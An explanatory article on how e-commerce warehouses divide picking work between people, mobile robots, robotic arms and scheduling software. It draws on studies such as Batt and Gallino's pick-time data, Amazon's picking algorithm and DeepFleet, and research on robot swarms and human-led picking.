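# Human labour and AI in e-commerce warehouses: how the work is divided and what automation changes

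## How an e-commerce warehouse works and where people are needed

An e-commerce warehouse, or fulfilment centre, stores goods and assembles individual customers' orders. It sends single items to people's homes, whereas traditional warehouses mostly send pallets and cartons to shops. Workers do much of this by hand, but increasingly they work beside mobile robots and robotic arms, with software assigning each worker's tasks. Machines have taken over some steps far more completely than others.

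### One order in two buildings

Rydström, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Work Organization, Work Environment, and Employment Conditions*, divide the handling of goods in a warehouse into unloading and unpacking, sorting goods onto shelves, order picking, packing, and stacking outgoing goods on pallets. Batt and Gallino (2018), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, studied a women's clothing retailer's warehouse in California where pickers worked on foot. Amazon's BFI4 warehouse in Kent, Washington, which opened in 2016, relies on robots to move its stock. Stroh (2026) toured it for the trade publication Supply Chain Dive and described it in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*.

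Stock arrives by lorry in packages that people unload. At the Kent site, staff put the packages on a conveyor belt. The California site had a separate area where workers processed incoming stock, including returns. Return rates of 20 to 30% are common for online clothing retailers.

The next step is stowing, or putting the arriving items into storage. In California a worker hung each garment on a rail. Signs divided the rails into numbered "bins" between 1.4 and 3.3 feet long, which held about 47 garments each on average. At Kent the worker stays at a workstation, and a low, wheeled robot called Hercules brings over a movable shelving unit, or pod. The worker no longer has to walk to the shelves, but still takes the goods out of a plastic tote and puts them on the pod.

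Order picking is the same operation in reverse. The California picker pushed a cart with a laptop that showed a photograph of the next garment and its item and bin numbers. She walked to the bin, looked through the rail for that one garment, scanned its barcode and put it in a box on the cart. At Kent, a robot brings the pod, a projector lights up the right part of it, and the picker moves the item into a tote. The pods and robots occupy a fenced area on four floors. When a robot stops or something blocks its path, an Amnesty Floor Monitor, whose job exists only because of the robots, restarts it or clears the obstruction.

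In California one picker normally collected all the garments for a shipment in sequence, so nobody had to bring the order together afterwards. A large site that splits the picking among many stations needs an extra step to sort the items into orders. At Kent, conveyors carry single-item and multi-item orders to packing on separate automated paths. One packing machine measures an item and cuts the wrapping to fit. People pack the orders with several items, such as the two shirts, using a system that suggests the box size and a machine that dispenses the tape. Employees then take the parcels to the dock, where trailers leave for sorting centres or for the delivery stations that send parcels out to customers.

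The Kent warehouse employs about 3,500 people, ten years after it opened as a robotic site. Machines there do most of the carrying between fixed points. People do most of the grasping, which means taking an object out of a crowded container, recognising it and putting it somewhere else. They also deal with whatever goes wrong.

### Why picking takes so much labour

Picking generally needs the most labour of these steps, as Rydström and colleagues note. Batt and Gallino cite estimates that it accounts for 55 to 65% of a warehouse's operating expenses. Those estimates were published in 1996 and 2007, before mobile robots became widespread, so the breakdown may well be different at a site like Kent.

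In *Warehousing in the e-commerce era*, Boysen, de Koster and Weidinger (2018) describe the typical online workload as large numbers of urgent orders, each for a few products in small quantities, and judge the traditional walk-and-pick warehouse often ill-suited to it. This is mostly because workers collect fewer items per trip. A worker who fetches a full carton for a shop collects dozens of items in one trip, whereas a customer's order for one shirt can take a whole trip by itself. A warehouse can let orders accumulate and send a picker round for many of them together, but a promise of fast delivery limits how long the orders can wait.

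Product variety also makes more work for pickers because of how these warehouses store things. Many use "chaotic storage", in which a worker puts each arriving item wherever there is room, next to unrelated products, and a computer records the place. Amazon and Walmart both do this. It saves space because a fixed place for every product would have to stay partly empty in case of returns. Space matters because fulfilment centres are often near big cities, where rents are high. But a picker who has reached the right bin still has to find the right item in it.

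A manual pick therefore has three parts, and the pick rate (items per worker per hour) follows from their sum in seconds:

pick rate = 3600 / (walking + searching + handling)

In an invented example, a picker spends 25 seconds walking and 12 seconds searching and handling for each pick, which allows about 97 picks an hour. Halving the walking time would raise the rate to about 147, while halving the searching and handling time would raise it only to about 116. Eliminating walking would raise it to 300 at most, and a real station would fall short of that whenever the worker had to wait for the next shelf. If real picks were like this one, walking would be the obvious thing to automate.

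The California data show in unusual detail whether they do look like this at one site. The warehouse covered 100,000 square feet, held about 180,000 items and shipped about 20,000 a day. Batt and Gallino obtained the time stamp of every pick from May 2014 to January 2015. They left out unusual orders, workers with ten or fewer days on the job and picks that took more than ten minutes. They also dropped the first pick of each shipment, because they could not tell where the picker had started. That left 2,427,758 picks by 526 workers.

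The average pick took 49.2 seconds, which would make about 73 an hour. Actual hourly output was presumably lower, since the figure leaves out trips back to the packing area. To separate the causes, the two researchers fitted an equation of this form:

ln(pick time) = worker's baseline + 0.0045 × distance + 0.0109 × density + time controls + error

Distance is the shortest route from the previous pick in feet, and density is the number of garments per foot of rail. The baseline varies by worker to account for differences in speed, and the controls account for month, weekday and hour. On average, each extra foot added 0.21 seconds, equivalent to an ordinary walking pace. Each extra garment per foot of rail added about half a second.

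Crowding raised the expected time from about 43 to 50 seconds, or 16%, over the range pickers normally met, from 9 to 22 garments per foot. Distance had a larger effect over its range, with the expected time rising from 35 seconds at 20 feet to almost 75 seconds at 192 feet. Earlier research on picking routes had mostly treated search time as negligible, which was plainly wrong at this site.

In the same data, the average distance per pick was 86.5 feet, which takes roughly 18 seconds to walk at 0.21 seconds a foot. That leaves a little over 30 seconds for searching, handling and scanning, so the proportions are nearly the reverse of those in the invented example. Removing the walk here would raise the rate from 73 picks an hour to about 110, a large gain but much less than a tripling. How much a warehouse gains from robots that fetch shelves depends heavily on how its pickers spend their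 time now.

Pickers also got faster with experience. Each time the total number of items a worker had picked doubled, their pick time fell by 4.2%, so a worker who went from 1,000 picks to 8,000 would take about 12% less time per pick. Batt and Gallino attribute the whole improvement to faster searching. In their preferred model, an extra garment per foot added 1.5 seconds to a novice's pick time and 0.2 seconds to a veteran's, a drop of 86%, while the time added by an extra foot of walking did not change with experience.

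That split is less certain than the average learning effect. It comes from a model in which experience can affect pick times only through distance and density. When the researchers also let experience shorten pick times directly, the link between experience and density disappeared. They preferred the narrower model partly because it scored better on a standard measure of fit. But the wider model includes the narrower one as a special case, so it should not fit appreciably worse, and the reported gap is hard to interpret. It is still quite plausible that experience helps people find items faster without making them walk any faster.

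Pickers' early speed was a poor predictor of their later speed. The researchers compared each picker's estimated pace after 100 picks with the pace after 36,000 and found a slightly negative correlation (−0.10). This suggests that keeping only the fastest beginners would not give a manager the fastest experienced pickers. In *Chaotic storage?*, a Wisconsin School of Business summary for managers, Batt argued that savings from a more experienced workforce would offset spending on pay, benefits and flexible hours. The study measured the value of experience but did not test whether such spending keeps people in the job.

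Batt and Gallino then simulated a small warehouse to test how a planner could use this knowledge. The usual rule sends a picker to the nearest bin that holds the item, while theirs sends her to the bin with the shortest expected pick time, which may be farther away but less crowded. Their rule cut time per order by 6.8% for novices and 0.5% for experienced pickers, but novices walked more than twice as far, 95 feet per pick instead of 42. Also matching orders to pickers reduced some of the extra walking, and the two changes together raised a three-person team's output by 4.7%, from 80.3 to 84.1 orders an hour. No warehouse tested the rule, and the simulation drew its pick times from the same fitted model that planned the routes, so these gains assume that the model is right.

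### Four kinds of automation

Goods-to-person systems bring the stock to a worker at a fixed station, so the worker doesn't have to walk to it. According to BloombergQuint, Amazon's pickers walked the aisles until 2012, sometimes using printouts to find items. That year the company bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts maker of squat robots that slide under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it away. Hercules, a later model in the same line, is about 20 centimetres high and can carry about 567 kilograms. Amazon has since introduced Sequoia, in which mobile robots and arms bring containers of goods to the stations instead of whole shelving units. The worker still has to find the item and pick it up.

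Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) travel with the pickers and leave the shelves where they are. A typical AMR carries bins, meets a worker at the right shelf, takes the item on board and drives the full load to packing. The worker no longer pushes a cart or makes the trips back to the packing area that the California pickers made, but still walks between shelves and searches them. Because the shelves stay in place, an operator can add AMRs to an existing building without first reorganising its storage.

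Robotic arms do the handling that other machines leave to people. Amazon's Robin lifts sealed parcels off a conveyor, Sparrow moves individual products between storage containers, and Vulcan reaches into the crowded compartments of a pod, including the top ones, about 2.4 metres up, which a person needs a ladder to reach. Items that an arm cannot grasp become exceptions and go to a human worker. Announcements are a poor guide to which robots are in use. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, on Amazon's news site in October 2025, but by the following February the company had added a note that it no longer used the system.

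Software can direct workers without robots, and it can change a job thoroughly even if every physical movement stays the same. In 2014, the laptop on the California picker's cart already set her next task, although it only listed bins in numerical order. At Kent, software controls the light that marks the item and suggests which box to use. More sophisticated programs assign workers to tasks, time them or compare their output with a target. Researchers call all of this algorithmic management. Some tools advise managers instead. Greenawalt describes Project Eluna as an AI system that helps the people who run a site make better-informed decisions.

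### Amazon's numbers and its weight in the evidence

Amazon had more than 1 million robots and more than 1.5 million full- and part-time employees in October 2026, according to *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026). Both figures come from Amazon, the headcount from its annual report for 2025. In 2025, GeekWire put the number of Amazon warehouse workers at about 1.2 million, based partly on public estimates.

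Most of Amazon's robots only move things. Scott Dresser, a vice president in charge of the company's robotics, said in an interview with the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), that Amazon had deployed only thousands of arms that can grasp goods or parcels. It expected to more than double that number during 2026. A machine that carries a shelf does one part of what a picker used to do, so the nearly equal numbers of robots and warehouse workers do not show how many jobs the robots have replaced.

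The California retailer shipped about 20,000 items a day in 2014 and 2015, with pickers on foot. At 49 seconds per item, picking took about 270 hours a day, or 34 eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks and trips to the packing area. Kent can handle more than 1 million items a day, at least fifty times as many. Dividing that figure by Kent's 3,500 workers would not measure productivity, because the million is a capacity and the headcount covers every job and shift.

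Evidence about warehouse automation comes disproportionately from Amazon, partly because of its size. The company has also used mobile robots for well over a decade and publishes a good deal about them. Outsiders can also study it without its cooperation. According to 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, compared robotic and non-robotic sites using injury records that Amazon had filed with the US government for 2017 to 2020. There is less research on other online retailers. Rydström and colleagues found 21 studies of gender, ethnicity and working conditions in warehouses, and identified only one as set specifically in online retail, though several others covered mixed or unspecified sites.

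This dependence on one company limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Amazon designs its own robots and builds warehouses around them; the switch to Kiva's machines, BloombergQuint notes, required a complete redesign of its fulfilment centres. Comparing its robotic and older sites therefore measures the combined effect of the robots, the new layout and whatever work pace the company sets at each site. A smaller firm that buys a few robots for an old building changes much less at once. Its goods may differ too. The California retailer stored almost everything on hangers and sent nearly every customer exactly five items, so there is no particular reason to expect a robot that suits Amazon's mix of products to save the same number of seconds there.

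## Robots that bring shelves to workers

In the goods-to-person system that Amazon acquired with Kiva, robots carry shelving units, called pods, from a storage floor to workers at stations around its edge. Swisslog, GreyOrange and several other companies have launched similar systems. When workers no longer have to walk to the shelves, their output depends largely on how many items they pick from each pod and how soon the next one arrives.

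### One trip by a pod

*Decision Rules for Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Merschformann, Lamballais and colleagues, 2018) sets out the decisions behind each trip: which station gets the order, which pod goes there, which robot carries it and by what route. Allgor, Cezik and Chen, who work for Amazon, explain in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) how the company adapted the system to its own warehouses.

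In the standard design, a worker fills several orders at once, each in its own bin. When an order is complete, the software assigns the station another from the backlog. Choosing one that needs an item from a pod already on its way saves a trip. Amazon instead splits up orders that contain several items. Different workers may pick the items at different times, and the items come together at a wall of shelves, where each unfinished order has its own shelf.

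The next decision is which pod to bring. Chaotic storage spreads each product over many pods, so more than one pod usually holds the item. Bringing the nearest one saves travel now, but a pod farther away may also hold three other products that customers have ordered.

A robot then drives to the pod, lifts it and carries it to the station. An empty robot can cut underneath the stored pods, but a loaded one has to keep to the aisles, which are one-way to prevent gridlock. At Amazon's site in West Deptford, New Jersey, the robots moved at 5 feet per second inside a large cage, according to Silverman (2019), in *How humans and robots work side-by-side in Amazon fulfillment centers*. That is barely faster than the California pickers, who covered a foot in about 0.21 seconds. The advantage comes from many robots moving at once while the worker keeps picking.

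At the station the robot joins a short queue, because the worker can handle only one pod at a time. The worker may take several items before the pod leaves. The robot then carries the pod to another station that needs it or back to storage, usually to a different spot than before. This lets the software move popular pods closer to the stations during the day. Stowing uses the same robots and the same cycle.

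The robot brings the whole pod even if the worker needs only one item from it. In a simulation by Merschformann and colleagues, a full pod held about 100 items.

### What limits a station's output

If a worker takes k items from each pod, needs h seconds to find and handle each one, and waits g seconds between pods, the station's hourly output is:

rate = 3600k / (kh + g)

Each pod takes kh + g seconds and yields k items. In an invented example, a pod yields an average of k = 1.5 items, each item takes h = 9 seconds to handle, and the worker waits g = 6 seconds between pods. Each pod then takes 19.5 seconds, so the worker handles about 277 items an hour and is busy 69% of the time. The worker spends the rest of the hour in about 185 six-second pauses.

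The number of robots this station needs depends on how long each trip takes. Suppose a robot takes 180 seconds, excluding time in the queue, to fetch a pod, present it, put it back and reach the next one. The station can accept a pod every 19.5 seconds, so it needs 180 / 19.5, or about nine robots. The table compares two ways to improve on this.

| | Items per pod (k) | Gap between pods (g) | Items per hour | Worker busy | Robots needed |
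|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.5 | 6 seconds | 277 | 69% | about 9 |
| Twice as many items per pod | 3 | 6 seconds | 327 | 82% | about 6 |
| Half the gap | 1.5 | 3 seconds | 327 | 82% | about 11 |

Doubling k and halving g have the same effect on output, because the formula can also be written as 3600 / (h + g/k), where only the ratio of g to k matters. But they have opposite effects on the number of robots the station needs. More items per pod means fewer trips and so fewer robots, even though each pod stays longer, while a shorter gap means more trips and more robots.

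Output rises by 18% without workers handling items any faster, because they spend about 49 minutes of each hour handling goods, up from 42. Their pauses shrink from more than 18 minutes an hour to less than 11, which affects how they experience the pace. With no pauses, the station would reach its maximum of 400 items an hour, and only faster handling could raise that limit.

Adding robots increases output only until the station reaches its limit. With the starting values, each robot makes 20 trips an hour and supplies 30 items, so five robots supply 150 items an hour and nine supply 270. A tenth brings the station to its limit of 277, and an eleventh adds nothing because pods are already arriving as fast as the station can take them. With 15 robots, each trip would take about 290 seconds instead of 180, and the robots would spend all the extra time queuing.

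In practice, pods do not arrive at perfectly even intervals, so a robot or two beyond the calculated number can still be useful. Chicago Booth's *How Online Retailers Can Fulfill Orders Better* reports that researchers who described the robot-dispatching algorithm of the Chinese retailer JD.com had not yet found a point at which more robots brought diminishing benefits, which seems to be evidence against a limit on useful robots. But a growing warehouse can add stations along with robots, and then the limit at each station may not show in the total.

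### Getting more out of each trip

Merschformann and colleagues tested 1,620 combinations of software decision rules on a simulated warehouse with 1,149 pods, 1,000 products, two picking stations and eight robots, about a third of which worked on restocking. They ran each combination ten times, for 48 simulated hours each time. On average, the picking stations were idle 45% of the time and each pod visit yielded 2.4 items. These averages include results from some naive rules, such as choosing at random, so they are not estimates for a real site.

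The rule for choosing the next order mattered most. When the software chose at random, the stations achieved 42% of their maximum output on average. When it chose the order that best matched the pods already on their way, they achieved 81%. The rule for choosing pods mattered much less, with averages between 49% and 62%. The rule for where to put them back hardly mattered, though the researchers expect it to matter more in a larger building. The ten best combinations of rules yielded between 3.8 and 6.4 items per visit, a wide range because shorter trips can make up for fewer items.

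*Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019) summarises a case study from online retail in which interviewees who work with these systems stressed that productivity depended on how many picks in a row they could make from one pod.

Amazon's experience is the best evidence from real warehouses. Its first robotic fulfilment centre opened in 2014 and was more efficient than the older sites, but the picking algorithm was poorly suited to it. It first selected the most urgent orders without regard to where the goods were, then looked for convenient pods. It also assigned the easiest picks first, so robots travelled farther and farther per item until new orders replenished the backlog. Because a site has a limited number of robots, workers could end up with nothing to pick.

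The redesigned program chooses the orders and the pods together. About once a minute, it uses the latest orders to draw up a schedule for the next few tens of minutes. The warehouse carries out the first minute of that schedule, and then the program makes a new one. With about 3.8 million variables, the full problem is too large to solve in the time available, so the program narrows it down in four phases. It works out how many items to pick in each part of the building, selects a small set of pods that hold those items, drafts a schedule for the next 15 minutes or so, and then searches for a better schedule close to the draft.

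If the program plans further ahead, it has more orders to choose from and can usually find more items to pick from each pod. However, the second item of a two-item order may then wait longer for a convenient pod, while the first occupies a shelf on the wall. When the wall fills up, picking has to slow down because newly picked items have nowhere to go. Amazon's managers chose a fixed planning horizon as a compromise, although Allgor and colleagues suggest that a longer one would suit peak season.

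The new algorithm cut the distance robots travelled per item by 62%. The sites needed 31% fewer robots, which saved about half a billion dollars between 2017 and 2020. By then the algorithm was running in all of Amazon's robotic centres in North America, more than 50 of them. These are company figures, but they come from a refereed paper and from live operation rather than simulation. The number of robots presumably fell by less than the distance because robots also spend time queuing, lifting pods and serving the stowing stations, and a better picking schedule does little to shorten that time.

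The 62% saving applies only to the robots. Allgor and colleagues give no figure for the change in items per worker-hour, so the saving does not show a gain in labour productivity. They also report that the system as a whole lets robotic centres hold 40% more stock in the same storage area than non-robotic centres.

### Grids and shuttles

Pods stand on the floor, so a tall building needs several storeys of them, as at Kent. Other goods-to-person systems use the height without extra floors. AutoStore, a Norwegian company, stacks bins in a dense block. Robots run on rails along the top, hoist a bin out and deliver it to a worker at the edge. If the right bin is near the bottom of its stack, the robots first have to move the bins above it. Ocado, the British online grocer, uses its own robots on a similar grid.

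Shuttle systems leave the bins on fixed racks and send small vehicles along each level to fetch them. Most need lifts to bring the bins down, but the French company Exotec makes robots that climb the racks. Researchers at Rotterdam School of Management who model these systems report that the climbing robots compare well with shuttles and lifts. They also found that letting different products share storage in AutoStore grids is more beneficial than giving each product its own.

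The station formula applies to all of these, with different values. A bin holds far fewer products than a pod, so k will often be lower, and the station has to exchange bins quickly to keep the worker supplied. But the worker looks into one bin at a convenient height instead of searching a tall set of shelves, which should reduce h. Which effect is larger depends on the goods and the orders.

Direct comparisons of tray and pod systems are scarce. *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* cites a simulation by Bozer and Aldarondo in which a system with four aisles of trays handled roughly as many items as a pod system with 50 robots. That result applies to the layout and orders they simulated and does not cover cost. They also found that the tray system was best balanced when fetching and returning a tray took about as long as picking from it, because neither the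 worker nor the machine then waited long for the other.

JD.com's logistics company combines floor robots, lifting robots and racks in a system called Zhilang. The company claims that Zhilang makes picking more than three times as efficient as traditional methods, according to *JD Logistics Introduces “Zhilang” Intelligent Warehousing Solution at CeMAT Asia 2024* (2024). A comparison with people on foot doesn't show whether a tall system is more efficient than a pod system, which would also compare well with people on foot.

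### Congestion, breakdowns and stations without pods

Robots get in one another's way. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper from Amazon Robotics, measures congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to this:

congestion delay = (actual time − free-flow time) / actual time

Free-flow time is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. A trip that takes 75 seconds instead of 60 has a congestion delay of 20% (15 of the 75 seconds). On storage floors, the blocks of pods leave robots with few routes. In centres where robots sort parcels, a rush of parcels for one destination can cause a jam at its drop-off point. Local hold-ups can spread as waves of stopping and starting, as on a motorway, or end in a deadlock, in which no robot can move until another does.

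Congestion makes the worker wait longer for the next pod. In the invented example, if it lengthened the robots' cycle from 180 to 220 seconds, nine robots would supply about 221 items an hour instead of 270. A manager could add robots to make up the difference, but they would increase the traffic and, on a crowded floor, might even reduce output.

Breakdowns have a similar effect. When one robot breaks down, a station with nine loses 30 items an hour, or 11% of its output, while a station with eleven loses nothing. A stopped robot in a one-way aisle also holds up those behind it. Retrieving items that fall off pods causes some delay too, because the technician who walks out to pick them up wears a vest that the robots can detect, and any robot that comes too close stops. Robotics 24/7's *Can Robots Help Build A Better Supply Chain Future?* quotes an Amazon technician who does this work.

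A station can also run out of pods even when robots are available. Amazon's centres may have more than ten physically separate storage zones, each with its own pods, robots and workers. If the software allocates too few items to one zone, the workers there have little to do, even if other zones are busy. The picking algorithm therefore has to balance the work between zones as well as find full pods.

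### DeepFleet and its 10%

Amazon's robots have mostly planned their routes separately, without allowing for what the others were about to do. Planning all the routes together would take too long. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes an early attempt at a compromise, a model that forecasts delays across the floor for the next 60 seconds so that each robot's route planner can avoid them. In simulations with real data on robot movements, the model raised the throughput of parcel-sorting centres by 4.4%. It also cut the error in predicted travel times by 30 to 40%.

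DeepFleet is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Amazon calls it a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers train on one general task and then adapt to many others. DeepFleet learns to predict what robots will do next, much as chatbots start by learning to predict the next word. Amazon trained it on records of where its robots were, which way they faced, where they were going and whether they were carrying anything.

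A trained model can estimate future robot traffic much more quickly than a simulation can. Amazon knows the rules its robots follow, so it could in principle simulate them, but Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power.

The paper compares four designs. The most accurate one overall predicts each robot's next action separately, using information about the robot, its last few moves, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor positions and the 100 nearest objects, such as pods. The action may be to drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A simple program then applies the predictions to the whole floor, making a robot wait if another has already reserved the space. Repeating these steps produces a forecast of the traffic.

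The researchers trained this design on about 5 million robot-hours of data, then tested how well it predicted the next 60 seconds, using seven days of records from seven floors that they had kept out of the training. Its predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, after an adjustment for differences in timing, and its estimate of congestion delay was off by 3.4%. A design that treated the floor as an image, with each position as a pixel, was off by 187% on congestion delay. The comparison is imperfect because the designs differed greatly in size and in the amount of training data, but the image approach clearly did badly.

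None of these tests measured whether the robots delivered pods any sooner. That claim comes from Amazon, which announced in June 2025 that DeepFleet would improve its robots' travel time by 10%. Amazon Science describes the 10% as an increase in the efficiency of "robot deployments". Neither page gives a baseline or explains how the company arrived at the number. It is also unclear how much DeepFleet was doing at the time. Amazon Science says it helps assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, but also describes predicting congestion as the initial use and assigning tasks as a longer-term goal.

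Even if the figure is right, it measures the robots' travel, not a station's output. Suppose that 120 of the 180 seconds in the invented example are travel. Cutting travel by 10% shortens the cycle to 168 seconds. A station with nine robots goes from 270 items an hour to its limit of 277, a gain of less than 3%. A station with five robots, where the worker spends much of the time waiting, gains about 7%. A site with plenty of robots would benefit mainly by needing fewer of them.

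### Giving each picker the right amount of work

All these calculations treat workers as identical. Wu, Luo and colleagues argue in *Human-Centric Order Picking* that software that ignores the differences between pickers makes poor use of both people and robots. In their account, pickers who work with robots do intense, repetitive work in one place and become the bottleneck.

The station formula shows why this might matter. Suppose two stations have nine robots each, and one picker needs 7 seconds per item while the other needs 11, with everything else as before. The faster picker could handle 327 items an hour but receives only 270. The slower one can handle 240, so the ninth robot there only lengthens the queue. Moving that robot to the faster picker raises the combined output from 510 to 540 items an hour, or 6%, without either picker working faster.

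Wu and colleagues' method has two stages. The first predicts how long each picker will take and how much that time will vary. Its model uses the averages of the features that describe a picker's behaviour and the way those features vary together. It limits the worst prediction errors consistent with these statistics, without assuming that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. In the second stage, an optimisation program uses the predictions to assign orders to pickers.

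The researchers worked with a large online retailer and tested the method in a simulation calibrated with data from JD.com. The method reduced the number of unfulfilled items by 14.2% and raised the pickers' average productivity by 7.5%. These gains are substantial for a change in software alone, but results in a live warehouse could differ, partly because people may change how they work once their speed affects what the system sends them.

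*Human-Centric Order Picking* also suggests that the method would raise pickers' incomes and help relieve stress and health problems. Higher output would raise incomes only where pay depends on output. The claim about stress has weaker support, because the simulation models orders and picking times but does not measure stress. Giving the fastest pickers more work also takes away some of their pauses.

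## Robots that travel with human pickers

Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) carry bins from shelf to shelf and then to packing, while people walk to the shelves and pick the items. Pickers therefore don't have to take each full cart to packing and return with an empty one.

### The trip to packing

If a picker collects n items per trip, spends p seconds on each and needs d seconds to go to packing and back, the hourly pick rate is:

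rate = 3600n / (np + d)

In an invented example, a picker collects ten items at 25 seconds each, including the walk between shelves, and then makes a 90-second trip to packing. The round takes 340 seconds, which gives 106 picks an hour. If a robot makes the trip instead, the rate rises 36%, to 144.

The gain from adding a robot depends mostly on how many items the picker collected per trip without one. A picker with a cart for 30 items makes 129 picks an hour alone, so the robot adds only 12%. With room for five items, the picker makes 84 picks an hour and the robot adds 72%.

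The robot in this example does not shorten the 25 seconds. The California pickers' average of 49 seconds per pick also excluded trips to packing, so a robot that only made those trips would not have reduced that average.

Waiting can easily cancel the gain in pick rate. An average wait of nine seconds per pick for a robot would bring the rate back down to 106 an hour. How long pickers wait depends on the number of robots. Suppose each robot stays with one picker for ten picks and then needs the same 90 seconds for its trip. Ten pickers with ten robots would then pick no more than they did with carts, because each picker would stand still for 90 seconds while the robot was away. Fourteen robots would be enough to bring all ten pickers to 144 an hour. A fifteenth would add nothing because, as with the station formula for pods, extra robots help only until the people are fully busy.

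### Staying with one robot or switching

A warehouse can pair people and robots in two main ways. Under a dedicated policy, also called system-directed, a picker completes a whole order with one robot. Under a swarm policy, the picker puts an item on one robot and walks to another, while the first robot drives to its next shelf, where another picker loads the next item.

Suppose an order has two items on shelves 60 metres apart, and the picker walks 1.5 metres a second. A picker who stays with the robot walks for 40 seconds to reach the second item. In a swarm, the robot travels the 60 metres alone, and the picker walks to a different robot, perhaps 15 metres away, in 10 seconds. The first robot may wait at the second shelf until a picker arrives. Swarming therefore saves pickers' walking time but uses more of the robots' time, which makes sense if robots are plentiful.

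Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Best Bot*, worked out when each policy gives the higher throughput. They modelled the swarm as a closed queueing network, in which a fixed number of robots cycle through the stages of their work. One stage needs both a robot and a picker, so whichever arrives first waits for the other. The speed of a stage depends on how many robots are there. For instance, a picker with ten waiting robots to choose from usually has a shorter walk than a picker with two.

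The researchers estimated these speeds by simulating large numbers of random trips, with different order sizes, layouts and rules for matching pickers to robots. They then used formulas to calculate throughput, and checked the results against more detailed simulations of 12,000 configurations. The average error was below 2%. The formulas and simulations agree closely, but this check does not test either against a working warehouse.

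The swarm policy generally performed better, and its advantage grew with the number of robots per picker and the robots' speed relative to the pickers. The dedicated policy was more effective when robots were few, orders were large, and robots and pickers moved at similar speeds. With a large order, the next item is probably close by, so the picker loses little by staying with the robot. With few robots, pickers under the swarm policy may have no robot to walk to. INFORMS's *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together Requires* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that smaller businesses may not be able to afford enough robots to get the full benefits of swarming.

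A warehouse can also divide the floor into zones. Each picker stays in one zone, and the robot travels alone from zone to zone, meeting a new picker in each. Kaveh Azadeh, then a doctoral student at Erasmus University Rotterdam, compared this with a system in which any free picker accompanies a robot through the whole building. His results appear in TKI Dinalog's *Mens en robot in magazijn* (2020) ("Human and robot in the warehouse"), the final report of a Dutch research project.

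In Azadeh's model, assigning pickers to zones gave higher throughput when orders had fewer than five lines (different products), and having pickers accompany the robot gave higher throughput when orders had more than twelve. The stops in a small order are far apart, so it is better for the robot to travel between them alone. In a large order the stops are close together, and it matters more that the robot never has to wait for a zone's only picker. Online shoppers usually place small orders, so zones or swarms should suit e-commerce better than they suit warehouses that supply shops.

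Azadeh then let the software switch between zoning and no zoning as the mix of waiting orders changed. The simulated warehouse had six pickers and received 100 orders an hour, three quarters of them small. The simulation measured performance by penalties for postponing orders, keeping them waiting and changing methods. With eight robots and many short aisles, switching produced total penalties 1.4% lower than constant zoning and 38.5% lower than no zoning. With 15 robots and very long aisles, the total was 62.6% lower than with constant zoning and 9.4% lower than with no zoning. The penalties don't include wages or spending on robots, so these percentages are not budget savings.

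### Keeping everyone in step

Swarming makes the work hard to schedule. *Human-Robot Cooperation* (Löffler, Boysen and Schneider, 2023) sets out the problem for a warehouse with many pickers and robots. The software has to plan each robot's stops and decide which picker meets it at each one. It tries to minimise the makespan, the time until the last order is finished. A pick can start only when both the robot and the picker have arrived, so every choice affects later ones.

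The three researchers devised a method that finds good, though not necessarily the best, schedules for more than 1,000 picking positions. With these schedules, pickers finished all the orders much sooner than pickers without robots, and also sooner than pickers who stayed with one robot for each order. The basic version of the problem assumes that everyone takes exactly as long as planned.

Pickers do not always keep to schedule, and a tight schedule passes their delays on. Suppose a picker needs 20 extra seconds to find an item. The robot then arrives 20 seconds late at its next shelf, where a second picker is already waiting. That picker is late for another robot, which keeps a third picker waiting. The three pickers have lost a minute between them, and the delay continues to spread until a gap in the schedule absorbs it. Löffler and colleagues call this a ripple effect. In their tests,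 splitting the workforce into smaller groups effectively reduced it, because a delay could no longer spread to everyone.

*Human-Robot Cooperation* also tested zones, which made the system slightly less flexible, and recommends them only where a site has organisational reasons for them. This does not really conflict with Azadeh's result, because his pickers had to accompany a robot for the whole order unless there were zones, whereas those in *Human-Robot Cooperation* could leave a robot after each item even without zones.

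Löffler and colleagues conclude that robots should travel about as fast as pickers, since slower ones reduce the system's performance. *Picking the Best Bot* found that the swarm's advantage over dedicated pairs grows when robots are even faster. Neither result comes from a real warehouse, where safety rules and crowded aisles may keep a robot well below its top speed.

### Who leads

In a swarm, the robot effectively directs the picker to the next location. The picker can also lead, setting off for the next shelf while the robot follows. MHL News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article in which researchers reported 8.3% higher productivity when people led than when robots did. The researchers linked this to self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people are more motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and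 connected to others.

The figure appears to come from a laboratory experiment by Alexandros Pasparakis, Jelle de Vries and René de Koster at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The comparison became the second study in Pasparakis's doctoral thesis, *Leader-follower relationships in technologically advanced operations* (2023), and the three researchers published it in a journal in February 2026 as *In control or under control?*. Despite the article's date, the experiment is at least seven years old, since Pasparakis was already presenting results in April 2019. The project studied robots of this kind in a laboratory because they were still rare in Dutch warehouses at the time.

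Sixty people picked orders from 300 locations in two aisles, and the researchers counted correct order lines and errors over 20 minutes. When the robot led, it drove to the next location on its own and waited. The picker had to find it, put the items on it and then look for another robot at the next location. When the human led, the picker moved from shelf to shelf, guided by a system such as voice or lights, with the robot close behind. In both arrangements, the robots took completed orders to the depot.

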